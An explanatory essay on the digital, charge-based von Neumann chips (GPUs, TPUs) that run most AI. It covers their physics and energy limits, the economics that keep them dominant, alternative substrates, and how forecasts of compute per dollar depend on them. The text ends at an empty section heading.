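# Irreversible Digital Hardware as the Basis of AI Computing, and the Alternatives to It

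## What is an irreversible, parallel von Neumann machine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots consist mostly of very long lists of numbers. Training or running one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on those numbers, mainly multiplication and addition. Almost all of it runs on digital silicon chips with many arithmetic units, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers call these chips accelerators, and each one is an irreversible, parallel von Neumann machine.

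Engineers have built other kinds of machine, including circuits that recover part of the energy of their signals, chips that compute inside their own memory, and devices that use light or quantum states in place of electric charge. These alternatives matter because forecasts of how cheap computing will become usually assume the present kind of machine, which turns almost all the energy of its signals into heat. The changes that another substrate (another kind of physical machine to compute on) could bring depend on which part of the phrase "irreversible, parallel von Neumann machine" does not apply to it.

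### Von Neumann

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described an electronic computer with separate parts for arithmetic, control and memory. The memory would hold both the program and the data. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) called the size of that memory "a critical consideration". To add two numbers, such a machine fetches an instruction from memory, fetches the numbers, adds them and writes the sum back. Every step except the addition moves information to or from memory, and the larger the memory, the further that information has to travel on average.

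Some people use the term more narrowly, for machines in which program and data share a single path to the processor. Designs with two paths are called Harvard architectures, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Von Neumann Is Struggling* treats them as a small change to the same pattern. For AI hardware, the important feature is the separation of memory from arithmetic. GPUs have this separation because, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, both data and code reach the arithmetic units from memory chips outside the processor.

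### Parallel: one matrix multiplication on a GPU

A parallel machine has many arithmetic units that work at the same time. This suits neural networks because their main operation is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls "a fundamental building block". A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of matrices A and B comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding up the results. No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough units could compute them all at once.

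One of NVIDIA's example network layers has 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and processes 512 pieces of data together as a "batch". Matrix A holds the data in 512 rows of 1,024 numbers. Matrix B holds the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, in 1,024 rows of 4,096. Their product has about 2.1 million entries, and each takes 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the computer's version of scientific notation). The layer therefore takes 2 × 512 × 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.3 billion, FLOP per batch.

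NVIDIA's H100 GPU dates from 2022, but engineers know its internals well. The sizes and speeds below come from *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google's online book *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). The route of the data comes from NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* (GEMM is general matrix multiplication).

Both matrices start in the 80 gigabytes of off-chip memory, on chips beside the processor. At two bytes per number, A takes up about 1 megabyte and B about 8.4 megabytes. The processor contains 132 smaller processors, called streaming multiprocessors. Software divides the result matrix into square tiles and assigns each tile to one multiprocessor. If the programmer picks tiles of 128 by 128 entries, there are 128 tiles, and nearly every multiprocessor gets one.

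To compute its tile, a multiprocessor needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B. It loads them in slices, say 64 numbers deep, so that 16 slices complete the job. Each slice occupies 32 kilobytes and passes through a 50-megabyte cache, shared by the whole chip, into the multiprocessor's shared memory, which is 256 kilobytes of fast on-chip storage. Neighbouring tiles need many of the same rows and columns, so the 128 multiprocessors together request about 67 megabytes, although A and B contain only 9.4. Ideally, the chip reads each number from off-chip memory once and gets the repeats from the cache.

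Smaller pieces move from shared memory into registers, the storage right beside the arithmetic units. Four Tensor Cores in each multiprocessor then do the multiplying. *How to Think About GPUs* estimates that each Tensor Core multiplies two 8-by-8 blocks every clock cycle, which is 512 multiplications with their additions. The running sums stay in registers until all 16 slices have been processed. While the Tensor Cores work on one slice, the hardware fetches the next so that they don't have to wait. The multiprocessor then writes the finished tile back to off-chip memory.

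At the H100's peak rates, the arithmetic takes 4.3 millionths of a second and the off-chip traffic takes 4.1, so the two are nearly balanced (real runs are slower than either figure). With a batch of one, the arithmetic shrinks 512-fold, but all 8.4 megabytes of weights must still be moved from off-chip memory. That takes 2.5 millionths of a second, and the Tensor Cores are idle for more than 99% of the time. This is a problem for chatbots, which write their answers one piece at a time. *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes that phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". The paper presents NVIDIA's newest GPU, which has 336 billion transistors, 896 Tensor Cores and 288 gigabytes of off-chip memory. It has six times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but must still fetch the weights from off-chip memory.

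### Precision, energy and price

The amount of work in a FLOP depends on how many bits each number has, so a FLOP count means little without the number format. The formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. NVIDIA rates the Rubin GPU at 33 trillion operations per second for 64-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion for FP16 and 35,000 trillion for FP4, so the rating for the same chip varies by a factor of about 1,000. The company also quotes 50,000 trillion for FP4, but that is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications that the hardware skips.

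Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or FLOP/J. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give the H100's speed as 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second and its power as 700 watts, which works out to about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

Price-performance, or FLOP per dollar, is the number of operations that one dollar buys over the life of a chip. Ho and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023 and assume five years of use and about $3,000 of electricity. At full speed throughout, the chip would perform nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations per dollar. The true number is lower because nobody keeps a chip fully busy for five years. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that price-performance can rise either because chips do more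 for the same price or because the same chips get cheaper.

### Irreversible, in two senses

The word "irreversible" covers a fact about logic and a fact about electricity, and it is easy to run them together.

Logical irreversibility occurs in the simplest circuits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1.

| First input | Second input | Output of AND |
|---|---|---|
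| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AND gate's output of 1 reveals both inputs, but a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and an average of about 0.8 come out. An operation is logically irreversible if its outputs don't always determine its inputs. Overwriting a stored number is also irreversible, as is ordinary multiplication, since 12 could come from 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. The circuit that Ho and colleagues use in their estimates for multiplying two 4-bit numbers contains 16 AND gates, so a Tensor Core constantly discards information.

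Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). In CMOS, a bit is held on a node, a small stretch of circuit that carries electric charge for a 1 and none for a 0. Transistors act as switches that connect the node to either the power supply or ground. Charging a node of capacitance C (the charge it holds per volt) to the supply voltage V takes CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this becomes heat during charging, and the other half, ½CV², is stored on the node. When the bit returns to 0, a transistor connects the node to ground, the charge drains away, and the stored energy also becomes heat. The next 1 therefore needs another CV² from the supply.

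Ho and colleagues give values for present chips of 2 picofarads per centimetre of wire and roughly 0.7 volts. At these values, a wire one micrometre long loses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules in each such cycle. This is about 34,000 times the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released on average by erasing one random bit at room temperature.

Erasing information and losing signal energy are separate things. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input is always recoverable and it erases no information. Yet a CMOS NOT gate still heats up like any other CMOS gate, because it charges and discharges its output node. Conversely, a circuit that charges and discharges its nodes slowly, a technique called adiabatic switching, can recover most of the signal energy even if its logic occasionally erases a bit. It then has to dissipate only the much smaller amount of energy that the erasures require. People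 have confused the two before. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer engineer remarks that Landauer proposed his limit only for irreversible computations, but that others often apply it to computing in general.

### A definition in five parts

Calculating how far today's kind of chip can improve requires a definition of it. Ho and colleagues give five conditions in Appendix A of their paper. The chip uses digital logic, its states are based on electric charge, and most of its operations are irreversible. Memory and logic are separate but connected, as in von Neumann's design. The chip also contains no engineered nanomaterials, which are materials deliberately structured at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. This last condition allows ordinary silicon with added impurities and FinFETs, the fin-shaped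 transistors in recent chips.

Each alternative violates at least one condition. The first six rows of the table follow the examples of Ho and colleagues, and the other four apply the same conditions to machines their appendix does not discuss.

| Alternative | Condition it gives up | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible and adiabatic circuits | Irreversible | Recover most of the signal energy |
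| In-memory computing, for example with memristors (resistors that keep a setting) | Von Neumann, often digital too | Do the arithmetic where the weights sit |
| Analog circuits, for example with floating-gate transistors | Digital | Represent a number by a continuous quantity |
| Optical interconnects | Charge-based | Carry signals as light |
| Spin-based devices | Charge-based | Store a bit in the magnetic orientation of electrons |
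| Carbon nanotube wires | No engineered nanomaterials | Replace the metal of the wires |
| Neuromorphic chips | Von Neumann, sometimes digital too | Spread memory among many small neuron-like units |
| Optical processors | Charge-based, usually digital too | Multiply with beams of light |
| Thermodynamic computers | Digital | Use thermal noise to draw random samples |
| Quantum computers | Digital and irreversible | Apply reversible operations to quantum states until a measurement |

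Some of the five conditions matter more than others. Nanotube wires would not change how a chip computes, whereas reversible logic would need different circuits throughout. The list was meant to identify technologies to which the paper's energy formulas apply, and an engineer with a different question might well choose other conditions.

### Serial, parallel and neuromorphic

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares the brain with the computers of 2021, Jacob Cannell defines a von Neumann machine only by whether its memory is separate from the units that compute. He therefore includes both serial machines, which carry out one simple instruction per clock cycle, and parallel machines, which carry out a great many. In his third kind, the neuromorphic machine, the same units compute and store memory, as synapses do in the brain.

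He compares serial and parallel machines on a flat device of 10 by 10 centimetres. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres, so a serial machine that must access a random memory location at every step manages only a few billion steps a second, however small its transistors are. The device has room for 10¹⁶ parts one nanometre across, and if all of them worked at once, the machine would have up to 16 orders of magnitude more potential. This estimate considers only geometry, not power. At the 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle of a short CMOS wire and a billion cycles a second, such a device would draw a gigawatt.

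Cannell's broader complaint is that computer scientists usually compare algorithms by counting steps, as if every memory access used the same resources, when accessing a larger memory uses more. A parallel machine still has this problem if its data are stored far away. Cannell rates neuromorphic machines as the best design in the long run because they avoid it. His argument is strongest for programs that jump around in memory. Matrix multiplication with a large batch is nearly the opposite case, because each weight fetched from distant memory is used in hundreds of multiplications. A neuromorphic machine also need not be reversible, since Cannell describes the brain's signalling as irreversible, like that of chips.

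### Where the label fits loosely

Accelerators have been moving away from the textbook von Neumann machine. The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units in which each unit passes numbers directly to its neighbour at every clock tick. A number read from memory once is used in a whole row of multiplications without going back to memory in between. TPUs also keep more data close to the arithmetic units. According to *How to Think About GPUs*, Google's TPU v5p has 128 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, where software can hold weights, compared with 32 megabytes of shared memory on an H100.

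Such a chip arguably does part of its computing among its memory, and how much of this it can do before "von Neumann" stops being the right term is a matter of taste. But a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs more than 500 times those 128 megabytes, so a single chip still has to fetch most of the weights from off-chip memory. A TPU clearly meets the other conditions, since it is digital, works with electric charge, and has logic that discards information. Moving data shorter distances takes shorter wires, which lowers the C in CV², but any charge a node takes up still drains to ground.

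## Why does almost all AI run on this kind of machine?

Today's AI accelerators descend from a chip designed for video games. Researchers had most of the mathematics of deep neural networks (those with many layers) decades before they had a machine that could train them in a reasonable time. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight during training, to 1963. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the kind of network that later proved good at recognising images. Most of the field accepted deep networks much later, and Hooker attributes the delay largely to hardware.

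Computers in those decades mostly ran on central processing units (CPUs), which are good at long sequences of varied instructions. A CPU of the time worked through the independent steps of a matrix multiplication more or less one by one and moved data to and from memory over a single channel.

Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. The best known is the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. According to Hooker, most of these machines suited logic programming, which dominated AI at the time. A few companies and laboratories made chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them.

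GPUs already had a consumer market in gaming when researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. Drawing a moving scene requires doing the same simple geometry for many points at once, and *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that this geometry consists of matrix multiplications. By Hooker's account, a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. People usually date the switch to GPUs to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that ran on them.

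*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) compares a typical CPU with a typical GPU. The GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed but does about 100 times as many calculations per tick, which makes it roughly 33 times faster if it stays busy. The paper also cites NVIDIA's own estimate from 2017 that AlexNet ran at least 35 times faster on a GPU. The GPU has 5 to 10 times the memory bandwidth but waits longer for each piece of data, so it does badly when the data a program will need next is hard to predict.

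Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable for a specialised chip: its steps can run in parallel, they follow a regular order, it needs few memory accesses for the amount of arithmetic, and it tolerates low precision, which allows smaller circuits. The matrix multiplications in neural networks have all four, at least with large batches.

### From GPUs to custom chips

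Once AI had become a big enough business, companies could afford to make chips only for AI. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for a single purpose. Bitcoin miners moved to ASICs years ago because mining repeats one fixed function, and *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that AI has no such function. Google's TPU is a compromise in which fixed circuits multiply matrices and software controls which matrices they multiply.

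Specialising this far did not bring an overwhelming advantage at first. Asterisk magazine reported in 2023 that third-generation TPUs were two to four times as fast as NVIDIA's V100, despite being made with an older process. But NVIDIA kept adding matrix hardware to its GPUs, and its H100 led a standard benchmark in 2022.

Custom chips have since taken a substantial share. The percentages below are calculated from shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The figures are in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100.

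| Designer | Main AI chip | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GPU | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD therefore made up about 71% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's chips about 27%. The measure ignores memory and software, so it is a rough guide to what the chips can do in practice. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google owned a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, with TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. All the chips in the table are irreversible, parallel von Neumann machines.

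Annual revenue at NVIDIA's data-centre business, which sells networking equipment as well as chips, grew from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that the business took in $107.6 billion in the single quarter to 25 October 2026. NVIDIA had also committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity.

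### Factories, volume and the two lanes

High volume makes chips cheap because most of the expense comes before the first one is sold. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that producing a specialised chip with the most advanced technology cost about $80 million in 2018. That is $8,000 per chip if it is spread over 10,000 chips, but $20 per chip if it is spread over 4 million. NVIDIA says it had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025.

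High volume matters even more for factories. A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the price had risen by 11% a year for 25 years. The number of companies that owned one fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16. Competing chip designers therefore share factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes both NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which Google orders through the chip company Broadcom. The same factories could make a new kind of circuit that uses ordinary transistors, but not one that needs new materials, for which Hooker gives a lead time of 10 to 20 years.

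For decades, CPUs improved so quickly that nearly everyone used the same kind of chip. At the peak, CPUs got 48% better each year, so a specialized chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in under two years. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that a maker would have had to build about a million of these chips to justify the investment, or about 83,000 if they were 100 times as fast as CPUs. From 2008 to 2013, CPUs improved by only 8% a year. At that rate, a twofold lead would last nine years, and the maker would have to build 81,000 chips if they were twice as fast, or 15,000 if they were 100 times as fast.

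Thompson and Spanuth argue that this slowdown is splitting computing into two lanes. Applications in the fast lane, such as deep learning, have calculations that suit special hardware and enough demand to pay for it. Applications in the slow lane stay on CPUs. Databases are there because their calculations fit special hardware poorly, and scientists with unusual problems are there because they need too few chips. Thousands of small users might together have enough demand but no way to organise a joint order, although a cloud company could finance the chip and rent it to them.

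A new substrate for AI has to compete in the fast lane, where the GPU is now the moving target that the CPU used to be. Asterisk gives a doubling time of roughly two years for GPU speed, and Hooker says that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. A rival designed to be twice as fast as today's best GPU could thus have no lead left on the day it goes on sale. (The advantage it would need depends on costs as well as speed.)

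### Software and changing models

Most AI software is written for GPUs, often using CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting software for a specialised processor costs $11 per line, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*. At that rate, moving a million-line program would cost $11 million, and an owner who had already paid that once would have a reason not to move again. Hooker adds that different chips support different operations, and that programmers often tune the most heavily used routines so closely to one chip that the code runs poorly on another.

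Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) describe a much older version of the same loop in *On the Basis of Brain*. Programmers wrote for von Neumann machines because everybody had one, and manufacturers improved those machines for the programs that existed. Machines that organise computation in other ways have no common programming model, so their software tends to work on only one device. Prytkova and Vannuccini conclude that a chip's ability to run many kinds of software remains crucial to its success, even when a less flexible chip would be faster or use less energy.

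Flexible hardware is worth more when nobody knows what the next models will look like. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. Development takes two to three years before that, so designers have to predict what AI models will need five or six years ahead. Those models will very likely still use matrix multiplication, but hard-wiring a chip for one particular model is much riskier, which helps explain why the industry hasn't specialised its chips as fully as Bitcoin miners have.

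### The hardware lottery

Researchers also adapt their models to the chips they have. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main historical example is the long delay before deep learning succeeded.

A more recent example is capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Hooker cites Barham and Isard, who found in 2019 that the unusual operations in these networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher with a limited budget would drop such an idea early, even if it was good. The choice of chips in published work is even narrower than in the market. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects, from counts up to June, that NVIDIA's chips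 will account for about 91% of the AI chip citations it tracks this year.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to today's language models. It warns that chips tuned for Transformers, the design behind most chatbots, could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it piece by piece. This example seems weaker because text diffusion models also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. An idea that needed a very different operation would be at a greater disadvantage.

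Algorithms also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, partly because this creates a market for it. Something like this happened with sparsity. Researchers found that they could delete many of a network's weights with little harm, but ordinary chips still multiplied by the resulting zeros. Manufacturers then began adding circuits that skip some of the zeros.

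Hooker concedes that the theory is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The history of deep learning is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but much weaker evidence that hardware is holding back another equally good idea now.

### The investment gap

Reversible computing, which aims to avoid erasing information and losing signal energy, has received very little funding. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in the field at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades. He contrasted this with the trillions invested in conventional computing, very roughly 100,000 times as much.

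NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was about $49 million an hour, so the company took in a sum of the same order as Frank's every hour or two. Spending might be a fairer comparison than revenue. By Thompson and Spanuth's count, Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a decade, which is still thousands of times Frank's sum.

Frank's figure is an informed guess by someone who would like the field to get more money, and it is now more than six years old. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that reversible computing would have succeeded with better funding. Investors may have stayed away because the idea was unpromising. Frank himself thought the change could take decades even after researchers solved the fundamental problems, and he did not know whether physics limits how fast a reversible machine can run at a given energy loss.

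### Best design, or locked in?

Irreversible, parallel von Neumann machines may dominate AI because they are physically the best way to do it. Another explanation is that past investment has locked the industry into using them, so better machines can't become established.

The move from CPUs to GPUs is evidence against a strong version of the lock-in argument. CPUs had the factories, software and money behind them, but AI researchers still switched to GPUs, which were about 35 times faster for their work. However, GPUs were already a mass-market product, funded by sales to gamers. The neural-network chips of the 1990s had no such funding and disappeared. A large technical advantage seems able to overcome lock-in if someone else has paid for the early development.

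Google's TPUs are a second case. They use neither NVIDIA's hardware nor its software, and they now make up about a fifth of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* projects direct sales to outside customers, such as the AI developer Anthropic, from 2026. So the industry is not locked in to one company or one chip design. But Google had unusual advantages, because it could design the chip, write the software and guarantee the demand itself.

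The spread of TPUs is much weaker evidence about the substrate. A TPU comes from the same factories as a GPU, uses the same kind of transistor and multiplies the same matrices, so Google never had to pay for a new manufacturing process or a new way of computing. The success of TPUs also doesn't show that this substrate is physically best, because they competed only with other chips of the same kind.

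To separate the two explanations, engineers would need to compare machines without the effects of past investment. Laboratories often make experimental chips with old manufacturing processes, so comparing one with the latest GPU measures differences in manufacturing as much as differences in design. A better test would compare it with a conventional circuit made with the same generation of manufacturing technology and count the energy used by the whole system, including memory. If the new design still performed worse after competent engineers had worked on it, physics would be the more likely explanation. Investment would be the more likely explanation if the new design performed better in that test and worse only against the latest GPU.

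Researchers have spent years tuning today's networks to GPUs, so a test that makes every machine run the same network favors GPUs, an effect of the hardware lottery. A fairer test would set a task and a required accuracy, and let each team choose its own model.

Markets where GPU software matters little would also help show whether lock-in is holding alternatives back. In battery-powered sensors, for instance, energy is scarce and there is less existing GPU code to protect. If alternatives fail there despite adequate funding, lock-in is a weak explanation. If they succeed there but still can't enter data centres, the costs of factories and software are the most likely reason, although a design that works well in a small sensor may also not scale up.

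## How do forecasts of compute per dollar rely on it?

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that irreversible, parallel von Neumann machines, or something that improves as steadily, will go on supplying the computation. Many of them begin with the amount of computation AI developers will be able to afford. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, forecasters get this amount by multiplying three quantities:

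effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is what a developer pays for the computation in one training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much more a FLOP achieves than in a base year because of better methods. If spending doubles, chips do 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold (2 × 1.5 × 3).

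Whether a forecast of FLOP per dollar assumes a particular kind of hardware depends on the forecaster's method. Some forecasters extend the past trend without specifying what kind of machine will produce the improvement. Others add up the improvements that engineers still expect from silicon, so their forecasts apply only to silicon.

### Cotra's price model

The best-known forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on comparisons with biology. According to a summary by Epoch AI, they range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, to about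 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the evolution of nervous systems.

Cotra started her estimate of the price of computation with NVIDIA's V100 GPU. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra used the rental price and assumed that training runs achieve about a third of a chip's peak speed. Her estimate is therefore the price per FLOP that a training run actually performs, and it includes electricity and the owner's profit as well as the chip.

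Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude, at about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 halvings, which would take 50 years at a constant rate. Even if chips were free, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would require chips about 20,000 times as energy-efficient as an H100.

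The 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise. Compute prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. According to the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in hardware, so she didn't want to project the trend from one slow decade over most of a century. A technical adviser also told her that NVIDIA's new A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

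She also checked the trend from the bottom up, by listing improvements that could make computation about 144 times cheaper in roughly 20 years:

| Source of the improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers recover their research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
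| Economies of scale, more specialisation and more optimisation | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

At one doubling every 2.5 years, a 144-fold improvement takes about 18 years, so the list fits the trend. Every row concerns digital silicon chips. The last three rows don't require faster chips, and two of them depend on progress slowing, because a chip is worth keeping longer if it stays competitive longer.

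The factor of 6 is a factor of 3 from cheaper communication times a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Cotra put communication at 70–80% of the cost of a GPU and suggested that chips with memory closer to the arithmetic could reduce it. Her factor of 3 looks slightly generous. If communication is 80% of the cost and engineers reduce it to the cost of the arithmetic, the total falls from 100 to 40, a factor of 2.5.

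Cotra began with 16-bit operations and counted the move to 8 bits as a doubling, so the operations in her ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP use half as many bits as the ones she started with. At fixed precision, her list gives a 72-fold improvement.

### What the ceiling includes

A 144-fold improvement is a little more than two orders of magnitude. Reaching six orders of magnitude would require computation to become about 7,000 times cheaper still, and nothing on Cotra's list would achieve that.

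Cotra did consider other substrates, although Epoch AI's summary lists new paradigms such as optical computing among the things her report ignores. Hadshar quotes her as seeing a "substantial possibility" of unforeseen improvements to silicon and of a move to "an exotic form of hardware". Optical computing seemed nearest to her, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further away. She would have bet that FLOP per dollar would eventually pass "the plateau", possibly by several orders of magnitude.

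It isn't clear which plateau she meant, but it was probably the level reached around 2040, when foreseeable improvements to silicon run out, because the passage refers back to her list of those improvements. In that case, the extra factor of 7,000 is her allowance for better silicon and new substrates together, without separate figures for each. If she meant the ceiling of 10²⁴, gains from new substrates would be on top of that ceiling.

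Cotra had little confidence in her forecast of compute per dollar. She considered her hardware price estimates the ones in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's own forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. She thought the forecast was most plausible up to about 2040.

### The tournament forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast the lowest price of a billion FLOP per second on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's units. Their median forecast was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price then halving every 4.1 years until 2050. At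 that rate, computation becomes about 70 times cheaper over 25 years, compared with about 1,000 times at Cotra's rate.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the tournament framed its question. It asked about retail prices, although large companies get discounts, and about processors in general, so improvements specific to deep learning didn't count. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to the superforecasters' lower expectations of new technologies such as optical computing. One team called optical neural networks a promising route to much lower prices, and another thought that new substrates could bring back a doubling time of one to two years. Other forecasters stressed physical limits. One suggested that FLOP rates might stop rising while memory kept improving, in which case FLOP per dollar would not capture that progress.

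However, the answers on price were poor evidence. One team noted in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those that chips had already achieved. Hadshar inferred the halving time from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so an error in the 2024 forecast also distorts the rate.

The rate at which computing prices fall matters a great deal in Cotra's model. Her own inputs give a chance of about 46% that someone can afford the computation for transformative AI by 2050. Using the superforecasters' medians for prices, spending and algorithms instead lowers that chance to about 20%. Slower growth in spending has the largest effect, followed by the slower fall in prices.

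### Epoch AI's limit for GPUs

Instead of a general price trend, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses a physical limit on the size of transistors. The model rests on data for 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explain 95% of the variation in their speed (both speed and features on a logarithmic scale): the number of cores, which are the small processors on the chip, and the process size, which is the length in nanometres that manufacturers use to name a generation of technology. That length no longer measures any particular part of a transistor, but it has followed transistor size closely. The fitted equation is

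log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size multiplies its speed by about 1.3. The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size that varies between simulations but is never much below 0.7 nanometres, which is not much larger than a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until a core has too few to work well. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and cores reach their limit in 2033. Performance then levels off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 32-bit precision and without Tensor Cores.

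Epoch AI converts this into a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This appears to be a mistake, because 10²² to 10²³ is the total number of operations one GPU performs in three years, or about 95 million seconds. It would be the number per dollar only if a GPU cost one dollar. At $1,000 per GPU, the limit would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, at least four orders of magnitude below Cotra's ceiling. Tensor Cores and lower-precision numbers would narrow that gap but probably not close it.

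The model deliberately excludes three-dimensional chips and other substrates. Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt that another technology will simply take over when transistors stop shrinking. A rival would need time and money to match the immense amount of research done on silicon, and some of the alternatives would also benefit from smaller transistors, so the size limit affects them too. Epoch AI also says that its expertise on the alternatives is limited.

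### Forecasting the stock of computation

Some newer forecasts predict the total amount of computation instead of its price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario published in 2025, projects that the world's stock of AI computation will grow 2.25-fold each year for three years, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million. This growth rate reflects both better chips and higher spending.

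The same group's December 2025 update, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, drops the comparison with the brain. Instead, it extrapolates from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Computation is still an input, and the model allows for its growth to slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

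In this model, AI speeds up software research but not hardware research. One of the developers corrects for this by hand, raising his probability of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, largely because AI could also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. A new substrate invented by AI would therefore affect his forecast only through that correction.

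### What chips have actually achieved

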